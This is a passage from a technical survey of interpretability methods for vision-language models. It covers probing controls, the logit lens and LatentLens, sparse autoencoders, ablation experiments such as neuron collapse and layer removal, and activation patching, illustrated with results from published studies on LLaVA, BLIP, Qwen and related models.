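*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although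 the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether a high control score always comes from the probe alone.

Researchers still use the idea, but adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying an activation from a language model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. One control gave all activations from the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this shuffled control. A probe for "sky" in a VLM would need a similar check, because sky is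 usually near the top of a photograph.

Probing a VLM also requires a control for the text. If the question mentions a banana, a probe may predict "yellow" from the activations at the question's positions even if the model was given no photograph. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding by Liao and colleagues that probes can overstate how much a VLM relies on an image unless researchers also test the probes with the image removed.

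These controls help establish that the information comes from the activation and, in the last case, from the picture. They cannot show that the model uses it, since the probe in the toy example would pass all of them.

### Reading visual tokens as words

The logit lens needs no training, so it cannot learn a task in the way a probe can. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at position i after layer l:

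z = W_U · h_i(l)

The tokens with the highest logits are the lens's reading of that position. Neo and colleagues applied the lens to the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. They had little reason to expect clear results, because LLaVA was never trained to predict a word at the position of an image patch.

In the later layers, many positions nevertheless decoded to words for what was in their patch. Patches of a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for a sweater with diamonds and crosses on it. Neo and colleagues measured this on 170 photographs with large objects from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. For each photograph, they calculated the share of patches covering the object that had its label as their top token. The average was 23.7% in each picture's best layer, which was usually about three-quarters of the way through the backbone. In Qwen2-VL-2B,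 a smaller model from another family, the figure was only 6.5%.

The 23.7% figure probably understates how often the readings made sense, because a patch that decoded to "diam" would count as a failure if COCO's label was "person". But a sensible reading can also mislead, as one did for a picture of a bunch of apples.

In the later layers, the logit lens produced number words at background positions in this picture, possibly a count of the apples. Neo and colleagues then ablated the visual tokens at those positions. In their main experiments, ablation meant replacing visual tokens with an average token before they entered the backbone. The model's description of the picture did not change, and the number words still appeared in the logit lens.

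The numbers therefore did not depend on what those background patches contained. Attention heads could have moved the information there from other parts of the picture. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be artefacts of the language model's processing. Someone who saw only the original readings might have concluded that the image encoder stores object counts in background patches.

The unchanged description does not rule out that the model uses these numbers, because the number words survived the ablation and were still available when the model wrote it. A proper test would be to overwrite the residual stream at those positions after the numbers had appeared, and then ask the model how many apples there were. Neo and colleagues have stronger evidence that the model uses information in the tokens that cover an object, because ablating those tokens did change its answers.

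Another difficulty is that the unembedding matrix converts vectors into predictions of the next token, which may not describe the current one. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a picture that contains printed text. At one visual token, the paper's own method returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. The researchers ran about three million image captions through the backbone as ordinary text and saved the vectors for individual words at eight layers. To read a visual token, LatentLens finds the five saved vectors closest to it in direction and returns their words and captions. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the picture.

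On average across 15 VLMs, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens and only 24% with the logit lens. The standard was generous, since a word counted even if it was only loosely related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the image. Both methods were held to the same standard, so much of what looked unreadable through the logit lens was readable with a better reference set. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the information they read from the tokens affects what the model does.

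### Splitting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A single visual token may carry information about a colour, a texture and an object at once, and a list of similar words doesn't separate them. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

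1. The researcher collects a large set of activations from one place in the model. Each is a vector x.
2. An encoder multiplies x, after subtracting a constant vector b, by a matrix and sets any negative results to zero: z = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)). The vector z usually has many more entries than x, and each entry is the strength of one feature.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features. Each feature k has a fixed direction d_k, so the result is x̂ = b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …
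4. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimise the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

5. The researcher, or another AI model, examines the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label.

The first term in the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer SAEs replace the second term with a fixed rule, such as keeping only the K strongest features.

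The loss doesn't refer to human concepts, and it can even favour features that mix them. Suppose "car" and "yellow" have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and an activation is 3 times the car direction plus 2 times the yellow direction. An SAE with a separate feature for each can reconstruct the activation perfectly at a penalty of 5λ. An SAE with a single "yellow car" feature along the combined direction can also reconstruct it perfectly, with a penalty of only √(3² + 2²)·λ, or about 3.6λ. If yellow cars are common enough in the training data, the SAE may learn the merged feature instead of the separate ones. Klotz and colleagues list this kind of merging as a known failure, along with the splitting of one concept across several features.

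### When visual activations come to match language features

An SAE trained on text can also test whether a language backbone represents images with the same features it uses for words. To test this, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a VLM from CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google language model. They froze both models and trained only a linear projector between them. Because Gemma was unchanged, existing SAEs for its text activations still fit, and the researchers could apply them to the visual tokens at every layer.

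They measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the visual activations and how many features this took. They then took the three strongest features for each image, excluding those active on too many inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions clearly matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the text features described the visual tokens poorly.

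This seems to conflict with LatentLens, which could interpret most visual tokens even before the first layer, but the two methods probably differ because they make different comparisons. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with text features from the same layer. Krojer and colleagues searched eight layers and found that visual tokens at the input were often most similar to text vectors from about layers 8 to 16. A visual token may enter the backbone already resembling half-processed text. It would then match text features poorly in the early layers and better in later ones, even if it changed little along the way.

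However, the result comes from an unusual VLM whose backbone could not adapt to images. The VLM answered only 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a visual reasoning test, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A backbone trained on images might match visual and text features at a different depth.

The semantic part of the test also depends on the SAE features being labelled correctly. Two studies of image encoders give reason for caution about such labels. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and on DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and matched the features to human-annotated concepts. They then made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature that represents stripes should activate when the stripes appear.

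Most existing measures of SAE quality could not reliably distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights, but the study's own matching and image-pair tests could. Larger SAEs matched the annotations better but tended to respond less accurately to the changed attribute, so moderate-sized SAEs performed best.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) scored each feature's label by how well it predicted the strength of the feature's response to patches of other images. Language models wrote the labels and made the predictions from them. The researchers checked this score in a study with human participants. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, did not correlate with the score or with one another. Neither study tested the language backbone of VLMs.

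### What the encoder's features support and what the model answers

For some visual tasks, researchers can compare the information in the encoder's output directly with the whole VLM's answers. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) paired each of four image encoders with Vicuna and trained only the projector, so each VLM received the same features that its encoder produced on its own.

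The six tasks require little knowledge beyond the picture. In three of them, the model must choose which of four lettered dots on one image matches a dot on another. Depending on the task, the matching dot marks the same point in the scene (low-level matching), the same part of another animal or vehicle (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). In the other three, the model must identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two pictures matches the style of a third, and which image in a set shows a different object.

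To solve the dot tasks from the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared the feature vector at the reference dot with the vectors at the four options and picked the most similar one, which required no training. For depth, they trained a small network to produce a depth map from the features. They then gave the VLMs the same problems as multiple-choice questions, once with the images and once with a blank input.

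| Task | CLIP features alone | VLM with CLIP | Same VLM, blank input | DINOv2 features alone | VLM with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Semantic correspondence | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Object affordance | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Depth | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
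| Different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the dot tasks and 50% on depth and art style. The VLMs did worse than their encoders on every task, and on several they did about as well without the image as with it. DINOv2's features were better than CLIP's on five of the six tasks, but this advantage largely disappeared in the VLMs.

Fu and colleagues applied their readouts to the visual tokens after the projector and at each layer of the backbone to check whether either had destroyed the information. On the four tasks they tested this way, the information generally survived, although some of it dropped sharply in the final layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped very little, so unclear wording was probably not the main problem.

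On most tasks, fine-tuning the backbone improved accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. It also reduced the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters regardless of the image. Fu and colleagues measured this tendency as the distance between how often the model chose each letter and how often each was correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. For semantic correspondence, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.078 after they fine-tuned the backbone, but rose to about 0.39 when they fine-tuned the projector or the encoder.

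These results are strong evidence that the failure arises mainly in the backbone, but they do not show that the backbone contained the answer and did not use it. The researchers specified which patches their readout should compare and how to compare them. The VLM had to interpret the question, find the dots, compare the features and turn the result into a letter, and it could have failed at any of these steps. Fine-tuning may also have added a new procedure to the backbone.

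Other research suggests that the backbone can usefully process visual information itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted attention in three CLIP-based VLMs and found that the backbone could largely compensate when the visual features carried less context from the rest of the image. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the backbone, then falls steeply.

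Whether the backbone uses visual information may depend on whether it has a word for what the image shows. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), VLMs were much better at matching things that have names than things that don't, although probes found enough information to match both kinds. The paper hypothesizes that the models convert what they see into words and compare those. If so, shapes without names would be hard to match even when the visual tokens represent them accurately.

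### Estimating how many errors involve unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often a VLM gives a wrong answer when its activations contain the evidence for the right one. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. One probe tests for the attribute and builds on the logit lens. For a yellow car, it takes the visual tokens that cover the car and checks, at every layer, how many other colour words rank below "yellow". A linear classifier then combines the results from all the layers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car.

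Both probes found the relevant evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the true share. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probes now missed the evidence:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original images ÷ miss rate on noisy images)

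Suppose the probes miss the evidence in 15% of the errors with the original images and in 60% with the noisy ones. The bound is then 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. Probes should miss absent evidence at least as often as evidence that noise has only weakened, which here means at least 60% of the time. If the evidence were absent in 25% of the errors, those cases alone would account for all the misses, since 25% × 60% = 15%. A larger absent share would produce more misses than the 15% in the example.

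The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption about the probes, which would fail if the probes often detected evidence that wasn't there, for instance because the backbone associates bananas with yellow whatever the picture shows.

An intervention gave the estimate some independent support. Increasing attention from the text to the object's visual tokens corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) likewise improved the accuracy of several VLM families by highlighting the regions that their deeper layers attended to.

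The probes had therefore identified something relevant to the answer, but nearly three-quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained after Veikherman and colleagues' intervention. In some of these cases, extra attention may not have been enough for the model to use the evidence. In others, the probes may have decoded something that the model had no way to use.

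## Removing parts, and what the damage shows

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also test what a model needs by ablating one part of it and checking how the answer changes. The part may be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a group of visual tokens.

If LLaVA-1.5 stopped answering "Yellow" after a researcher ablated one attention head, that alone would not show that the head detects colours. The interpretation also depends on what replaced the head's output and what else went wrong.

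### Choosing a replacement

Nobody can simply delete an activation, because the next layer has to receive some number. Researchers usually write in zero, the part's average over many inputs (mean ablation), its value from a different input (resample ablation) or random noise. These choices differ because a part's output usually has a constant component and a varying one:

a(x) = m + v(x)

Here m is the average output over many inputs, and v(x) is what the input x adds to it. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only v(x). Resample ablation keeps m but replaces v(x) with the value for another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they keep activations closer to their normal range. However, both methods delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every picture in the set shows a yellow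 car, the average activation may still encode "yellow".

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, showed that setting activations to zero can do far more damage than setting them to their averages. In Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, they found up to four activations per layer that were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 10,000 times the median, and its value barely changed from one input to another. When they set these activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they used the averages instead, accuracy stayed at 68.9%, which shows that the model needed the average values but that their variation between inputs made almost no difference.

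Replacing values with zeros instead of their average matters less when that average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a small Gemma model by overwriting some of its weights. Zeros had nearly the same effect as the overall average, which was tiny.

The choice of replacement values can matter more when a researcher replaces most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as the mechanism behind a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. Testing only with zeros would have made the proposed mechanism look much better supported.

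### From damage to function

The reasoning behind ablating parts of a neural network comes from the study of brain injuries. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had been able to say little except "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and linked that region to the production of speech.

1. The intact model performs a task.
2. After a researcher removes part P, the model fails at the task.
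3. Therefore, P's function is to perform the task.

If a model fails at a task after a part is removed, the experiment shows only that the model's success depended on that part or on something else the removal disturbed. It is also unsafe to infer from a lack of damage that the part has no function.

Suppose a model answers "Yellow" whenever at least one of two attention heads, A and B, detects yellow:

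answer = A OR B

For a picture of a yellow car, heads A and B both output 1. If a researcher removes A, the model computes 0 OR 1, which is still 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing only B doesn't change it either. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would change the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by measuring the effect of removing a head when other heads are already missing. Testing every combination is not feasible, because the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B form more than 500,000 pairs and far more groups of three or four.

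The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part performs a function because removing it stops that function. Removing a television's power supply makes the picture disappear, but the power supply doesn't form the picture. The sound disappears too, which suggests that the part has a more general role. To argue that a part has a specific function, a researcher therefore has to show that other abilities survive its removal and that removing similar parts does less damage.

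Neuropsychologists look for an even stronger pattern called a double dissociation. One patient might have trouble producing speech but understand it well, while another with a different injury speaks fluently but understands little. A general loss of brain function would not explain both cases.

### Removing the tokens that cover an object

Neo and colleagues' main ablations of LLaVA-1.5 come close to this standard. They wanted to know which visual tokens carry information about an object. Information about a dog might be in the tokens that cover the dog, or the image encoder might have spread it across the whole picture. It might also be in register tokens, which are background tokens with unusually large vectors that earlier research had linked to information about the whole image.

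Neo and colleagues chose photographs that contained few objects and only one small example of the target object, then made a copy of each with noise covering the target. They kept a photograph only if LLaVA identified the object in the original but not in the noisy copy. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the surroundings and left 4,318 images.

They replaced selected visual tokens with an average token calculated from 50,000 other images. They then asked the model to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

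| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Highest gradient scores | 100 | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

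The comparison with random tokens shows that the damage did not come simply from losing 30 or 40 tokens. Choosing tokens by gradient score is a tougher comparison, because the scores estimate how much each token contributes to the logit for "Yes" when the model is asked whether the object is present. Neo and colleagues had to replace about 100 tokens chosen this way to do as much damage as they did with 33 tokens on and around the object.

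Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the damage, so tokens just outside the object's outline probably contain some information about it. Replacing the register tokens had little effect, although there were only about three per image.

The first two columns of results may come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Apart from the random-token results, every percentage that Neo and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 in those columns is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests they tested about 39 images. The questions came from a separate set of 100 hand-picked images. However, the pattern was similar in LLaVA-Phi, a related VLM with a different backbone. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens in that model made 83% of descriptions, 86% of yes/no answers and 96% of answers to questions wrong.

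This is good evidence that LLaVA relies on tokens at and around an object to identify it. A further check would be to ask about a different object in the same picture, which LLaVA should still be able to identify. The experiment doesn't show how the information gets from those tokens to the answer. Researchers can investigate that by blocking attention between positions (attention knockout).

Removing attention heads can also do selective damage. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) ablated the heads that contributed most to a VLM's use of the image. Captions got worse with 5 heads removed, and worse still with 10. With 50 removed, the model relied heavily on what captions usually contain instead of on the picture. It could still write captions, so the damage was more specific than a general breakdown.

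### Collapse after the loss of four neurons

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core*, looked for a general breakdown on purpose. They wanted to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal would make a VLM unusable. They ranked neurons by an importance score averaged over many images:

importance = average of |gradient|^α · |activation|

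The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's loss. Lu and colleagues then masked neurons from the top of the list down and tracked the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, and its CLIP score, which measures how well its output matches the picture. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and its CLIP score fell to 22 or below, about the level of a randomly chosen caption.

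The table shows the range across ten kinds of object. For the vision parts, it gives the number of neurons needed to lower the CLIP score to about 22 while perplexity stayed fairly stable.

| Part masked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons inside the backbone's MLPs | 5 | 1,200–10,600 | Collapse |
| Outputs of the backbone's MLPs | 4 | 1,000–14,400 | Collapse |
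| Projector or Q-Former | 2,500–4,000 of 4,096 | 30–150 of 9,216 | Poor match to the picture |
| Image encoder | 17,500–30,000 of 98,304 | 20,000–62,500 of 239,616 | Poor match to the picture |

After the collapse, LLaVA produced no text or repeated the same characters. The same few neurons were critical for all ten kinds of object. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a 2026 workshop version of the study, puts the number for InstructBLIP at a few thousand.

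LLaVA-1.5 therefore has a few single points of failure, even though it tolerates the loss of most individual neurons. Lu and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit them. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied had a similar weakness.

Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the two models differently, so InstructBLIP may not be hundreds of times more robust. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which ranks neurons only by the size of their activations. For InstructBLIP they set α to 1, which also takes the gradient into account. Each count is only an upper limit on the smallest number of neurons whose removal would cause a collapse, and a different ranking might find a much smaller set in InstructBLIP.

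LLaVA may need these neurons simply to function, so the result also doesn't show that they store its knowledge of language. LLaVA-1.5's backbone is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the model in which Sun and colleagues found the massive activations. Those activations occupy two fixed positions in the residual stream vector, appear abruptly after the second layer and shrink in the last few layers. Two of the four critical MLP outputs in LLaVA are also in the second layer, and the other two are in the second-to-last. *House of Cards* (2024) traced massive activations in a later Llama model to an MLP. A ranking based only on size would probably pick out the neurons that produce them.

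If this explanation is right, masking the four outputs removed a constant that the backbone depends on for every input. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could by setting the outputs to their averages instead of masking them. If LLaVA then worked normally, the collapse would be very weak evidence about how it processes language or images.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the damage to the backbone disables both comprehension and generation. But text is LLaVA's only way to express what it has understood, so a model that recognised every object and could no longer write would get the same CLIP score as one that recognised nothing. The experiments on the vision parts show that a VLM can lose its ability to understand the picture and still write fluently. The study could not show the reverse, because none of its tests could detect intact vision in a model that had stopped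 writing. One way to look for it would be to probe the visual tokens for the object after the collapse.

### When removing a layer improves the score

Some ablations make a model better at a task. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the attention weights to zero in one backbone layer at a time. The layer's MLP still worked, and the residual stream carried information past the layer. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, removing a single layer's attention raised the score by more than 5% on 54.1% of the tasks for LLaVA-NeXT and 75.6% for Qwen-VL. The researchers call layers that lower a task's score in this way "task-interfering layers".

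LLaVA-NeXT has 32 layers to choose from, so some apparent improvements are bound to be luck. Suppose that removing a layer has a 10% chance of producing such a gain at random, and that the layers are independent. The chance that at least one layer produces it is then

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test. They used 10, 15 or 20 sample questions from a task to choose the layer, then measured the effect on other questions from the same task. The average changes, in percentage points, were much smaller.

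| Model | Tasks | 10 sample questions | 15 sample questions | 20 sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 10 | +3.9 | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10 | +1.7 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| InternVL2-26B | 8 | +3.2 | +2.4 | Not reported |

Qwen2-VL's largest gain, 16.6 points on questions about maps, occurred only with 15 sample questions. The gain on map questions was 2.4 points with 10 sample questions and zero with 20. The percentages are consistent with a test of 42 questions, in which case the largest gain would be seven more correct answers.

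Liu and colleagues also focused on tasks where the original model did badly, and they do not claim that the method helps in general. When they applied it to all six categories of the MMStar benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT improved by an average of only 0.3 points and did worse in two categories.

Better evidence that the effect is systematic comes from a comparison of nearly 100 tasks. For each task T, Liu and colleagues recorded how removing each layer changed the model's accuracy:

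v_i(T) = accuracy without layer i − accuracy of the intact model

Tasks that seem to need similar skills, such as arithmetic and mathematical word problems, had similar patterns across the layers. Random noise in individual tasks would not produce this grouping. But the patterns differed between models, so a layer that lowers the score in one VLM may be useful in another.

Liu and colleagues got similar results when they set every weight in the attention module to the same small value instead of zero, but worse results when they replaced the weights with their average. Random noise made the model's output incoherent. Zeroing MLPs in the early layers or the last layer caused a collapse, while zeroing those in the middle layers produced no significant gains.

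Liu and colleagues suggest that each layer is a compromise between many tasks, so its contribution can be useful on average but harmful for a particular one. Alternatively, some of these layers may make the model favour certain answer letters, which could affect the scores because most of the tasks were multiple-choice. Shuffling the answer options before and after the ablation would help separate the two explanations.

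Engineers often retrain a model after removing several layers at once, which further complicates measuring the damage. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, removed between 10% and 40% of the middle layers from two Qwen3-VL models and then briefly fine-tuned them. The choice of layers mattered most when they removed only a few. Because fine-tuning can adjust the remaining layers to compensate, the final scores do not show how much the original model depended on the missing ones.

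### When other parts make up for the loss

Other parts of a model can make up for an ablated part, even without retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and used the unembedding matrix to measure how much each remaining layer contributed to the logit of the original answer.

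In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer's logit. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the logit also lowered it less. Suppose that layer 18 normally adds 3 to the logit. If layer 20's contribution rises from 1 to 2.5 when layer 18 is removed, the logit falls by only 1.5. Someone who measured only this drop would think layer 18 was half as important as it was. On average, later layers compensated for only part of the ablated layer's effect.

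Some models learn to cope with missing parts because their developers switch off random units during training, a technique called dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

In October 2026, a study of text-only models proposed a simpler explanation, in which no component needs to detect the damage or switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked language models whether statements were true or false. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They changed the strength of the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how a later component's contribution to the right answer responded:

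E(λ) = own + γ · λ

At λ = 1, the signal has its normal strength. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The constant γ measures how the later component responds to the signal, and "own" is that component's contribution when λ is 0.

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −2. With the signal intact, the later component contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +1. The component follows the same formula in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the missing signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably in this roughly linear way, and 52 of those had a negative γ.

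This account gives another reason to be careful about replacements. Zero and mean ablation set λ to values that depend on the prompt, so two researchers who both say they "removed" a neuron may have removed different amounts of its signal. Ahmad and colleagues suggest measuring the response at several values of λ instead of relying on a single ablation.

The evidence for compensation in VLMs is weaker. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed a concept instead of a component. For an object such as a cat, they recorded activations for pairs of images with and without it and averaged the differences to get a vector v. While the model was describing a picture of the object, they subtracted this vector from the residual stream at one layer:

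h → h − α · v

When Deng and colleagues subtracted the vector, the model mentioned the object much less often, especially when they subtracted it in deeper layers. But the logit for the object's name rose by about 14 to 18 (its exponential rose by a factor of 10⁶ to 10⁸). They suggest that the model was compensating by attending more to the object in the image, but acknowledge that they inferred this from the intervention's results and did not observe it directly. Their explanation also refers to cross-attention layers, which the VLMs in the study do not have, although ordinary attention to the visual tokens could do the same thing.

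A higher logit doesn't necessarily make a word more likely. If the subtraction raised the logits of many other words by at least as much, the object's name could have become less likely without any compensation. Comparing the name's logit with those of competing words would test this, and measuring attention to the object's visual tokens before and after the subtraction would test the proposed mechanism.

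## Swapping activations to trace where visual information travels

Researchers trace how information in visual tokens reaches the answer by copying activations from one run of a model into another (activation patching) or blocking attention between chosen positions (attention knockout). Studies using these methods have disagreed about whether the information in a VLM goes directly from the visual tokens to the answer or first passes through the question's tokens.

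### Three runs and a score

An activation patching experiment usually has three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original picture and question. The researcher saves the activations and the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher alters the picture or the question so that the correct answer becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the model receives the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

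Many papers call this version of the method causal tracing. They often report how much of the lost probability comes back:

recovery = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Yellow" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the researcher restores one activation. The recovery score is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5.

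A score of 0.5 does not mean that the activation holds half of the information. If two attention heads each carry the colour, restoring one of them gives a score of 1 if either is enough, but may give 0 if the model needs both. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0. *Where To Look?* (2026), which applies the method to image encoders, notes that a patch can restore more than the corruption removed. A patch that makes the correct answer even less likely gives a negative score.

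Some high scores are guaranteed. Restoring the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always gives a score of 1, however the model computed that vector, because the next word depends only on it.

### Adding noise to the whole picture

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. They applied it to BLIP, using questions such as "What is the color of the animal?" BLIP answered about 80% of colour questions correctly but only 3% of counting questions, partly because it wrote numbers as digits when the dataset expected words.

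To corrupt a picture, they multiplied all 577 of its patch embeddings by random noise. They tried a wide range of noise levels and chose an intermediate one, because weak noise made recovery trivial and very strong noise made it impossible. They then restored one token position in one layer at a time and averaged the scores over 200 pictures.

BLIP's question encoder and answer decoder each have 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. In the question encoder, restoring activations had much effect only at layer 11. In the decoder, the effects were concentrated in layers 9 to 11.

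Palit and colleagues offered two explanations. BLIP might process the image and the question separately until the last few layers. Or the image might matter earlier too, but the final layers might override what the earlier ones computed.

Later layers in BLIP may override a restored activation, because every layer of the question encoder has its own cross-attention to the image. If a researcher restores a position in layer 4, layers 5 to 11 all attend to the noisy image again. Layer 11 is the last layer, so nothing in the encoder can undo a restoration there. Restoring late layers could therefore have a larger effect even if BLIP had used the image throughout.

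In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, including Palit, repeated the test on BLIP, but corrupted each picture by replacing it with another rather than by adding noise. The two pictures differed mainly in one respect, such as whether a puppy or a goat was lying on grass. The model had to choose between two answers, one for each picture.

With noise, only the last MLP layer had a large effect, much as in the earlier study. With the pairs of pictures, the middle layers did too. The pattern was similar when the researchers made the second picture by editing the first with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

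Golovanevsky and colleagues also patched individual attention heads. One cross-attention head in layer 3 had a large effect in all three datasets, and its attention linked an object's name to the image patches that showed it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that BLIP keeps image and text separate until the end.

One of their arguments for using image pairs is that the method highlights the middle layers, which are also important in text-only models. This is weaker evidence than the agreement between real and edited pairs, because whether VLMs work like text-only models is part of what such experiments are meant to find out.

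### What to change between the runs

Noise causes more trouble in LLaVA than in a text-only model. Basu and colleagues point out that experiments on text usually add noise to fewer than five tokens, whereas LLaVA has 576 visual tokens. When they added noise to all 576 and to the words that referred to the picture, they could not recover the answer even by restoring ten layers at a time.

If an attention head attends equally to all 576 visual tokens, restoring one of them repairs only 1/576 of what the head copies, and the rest still comes from noisy tokens. Strong noise can also produce activations unlike any the model normally handles, and Golovanevsky and colleagues cite evidence from text-only models that this can create misleading effects. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the method, adding noise to every visual token in models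 from four families and then restoring one component at a time.

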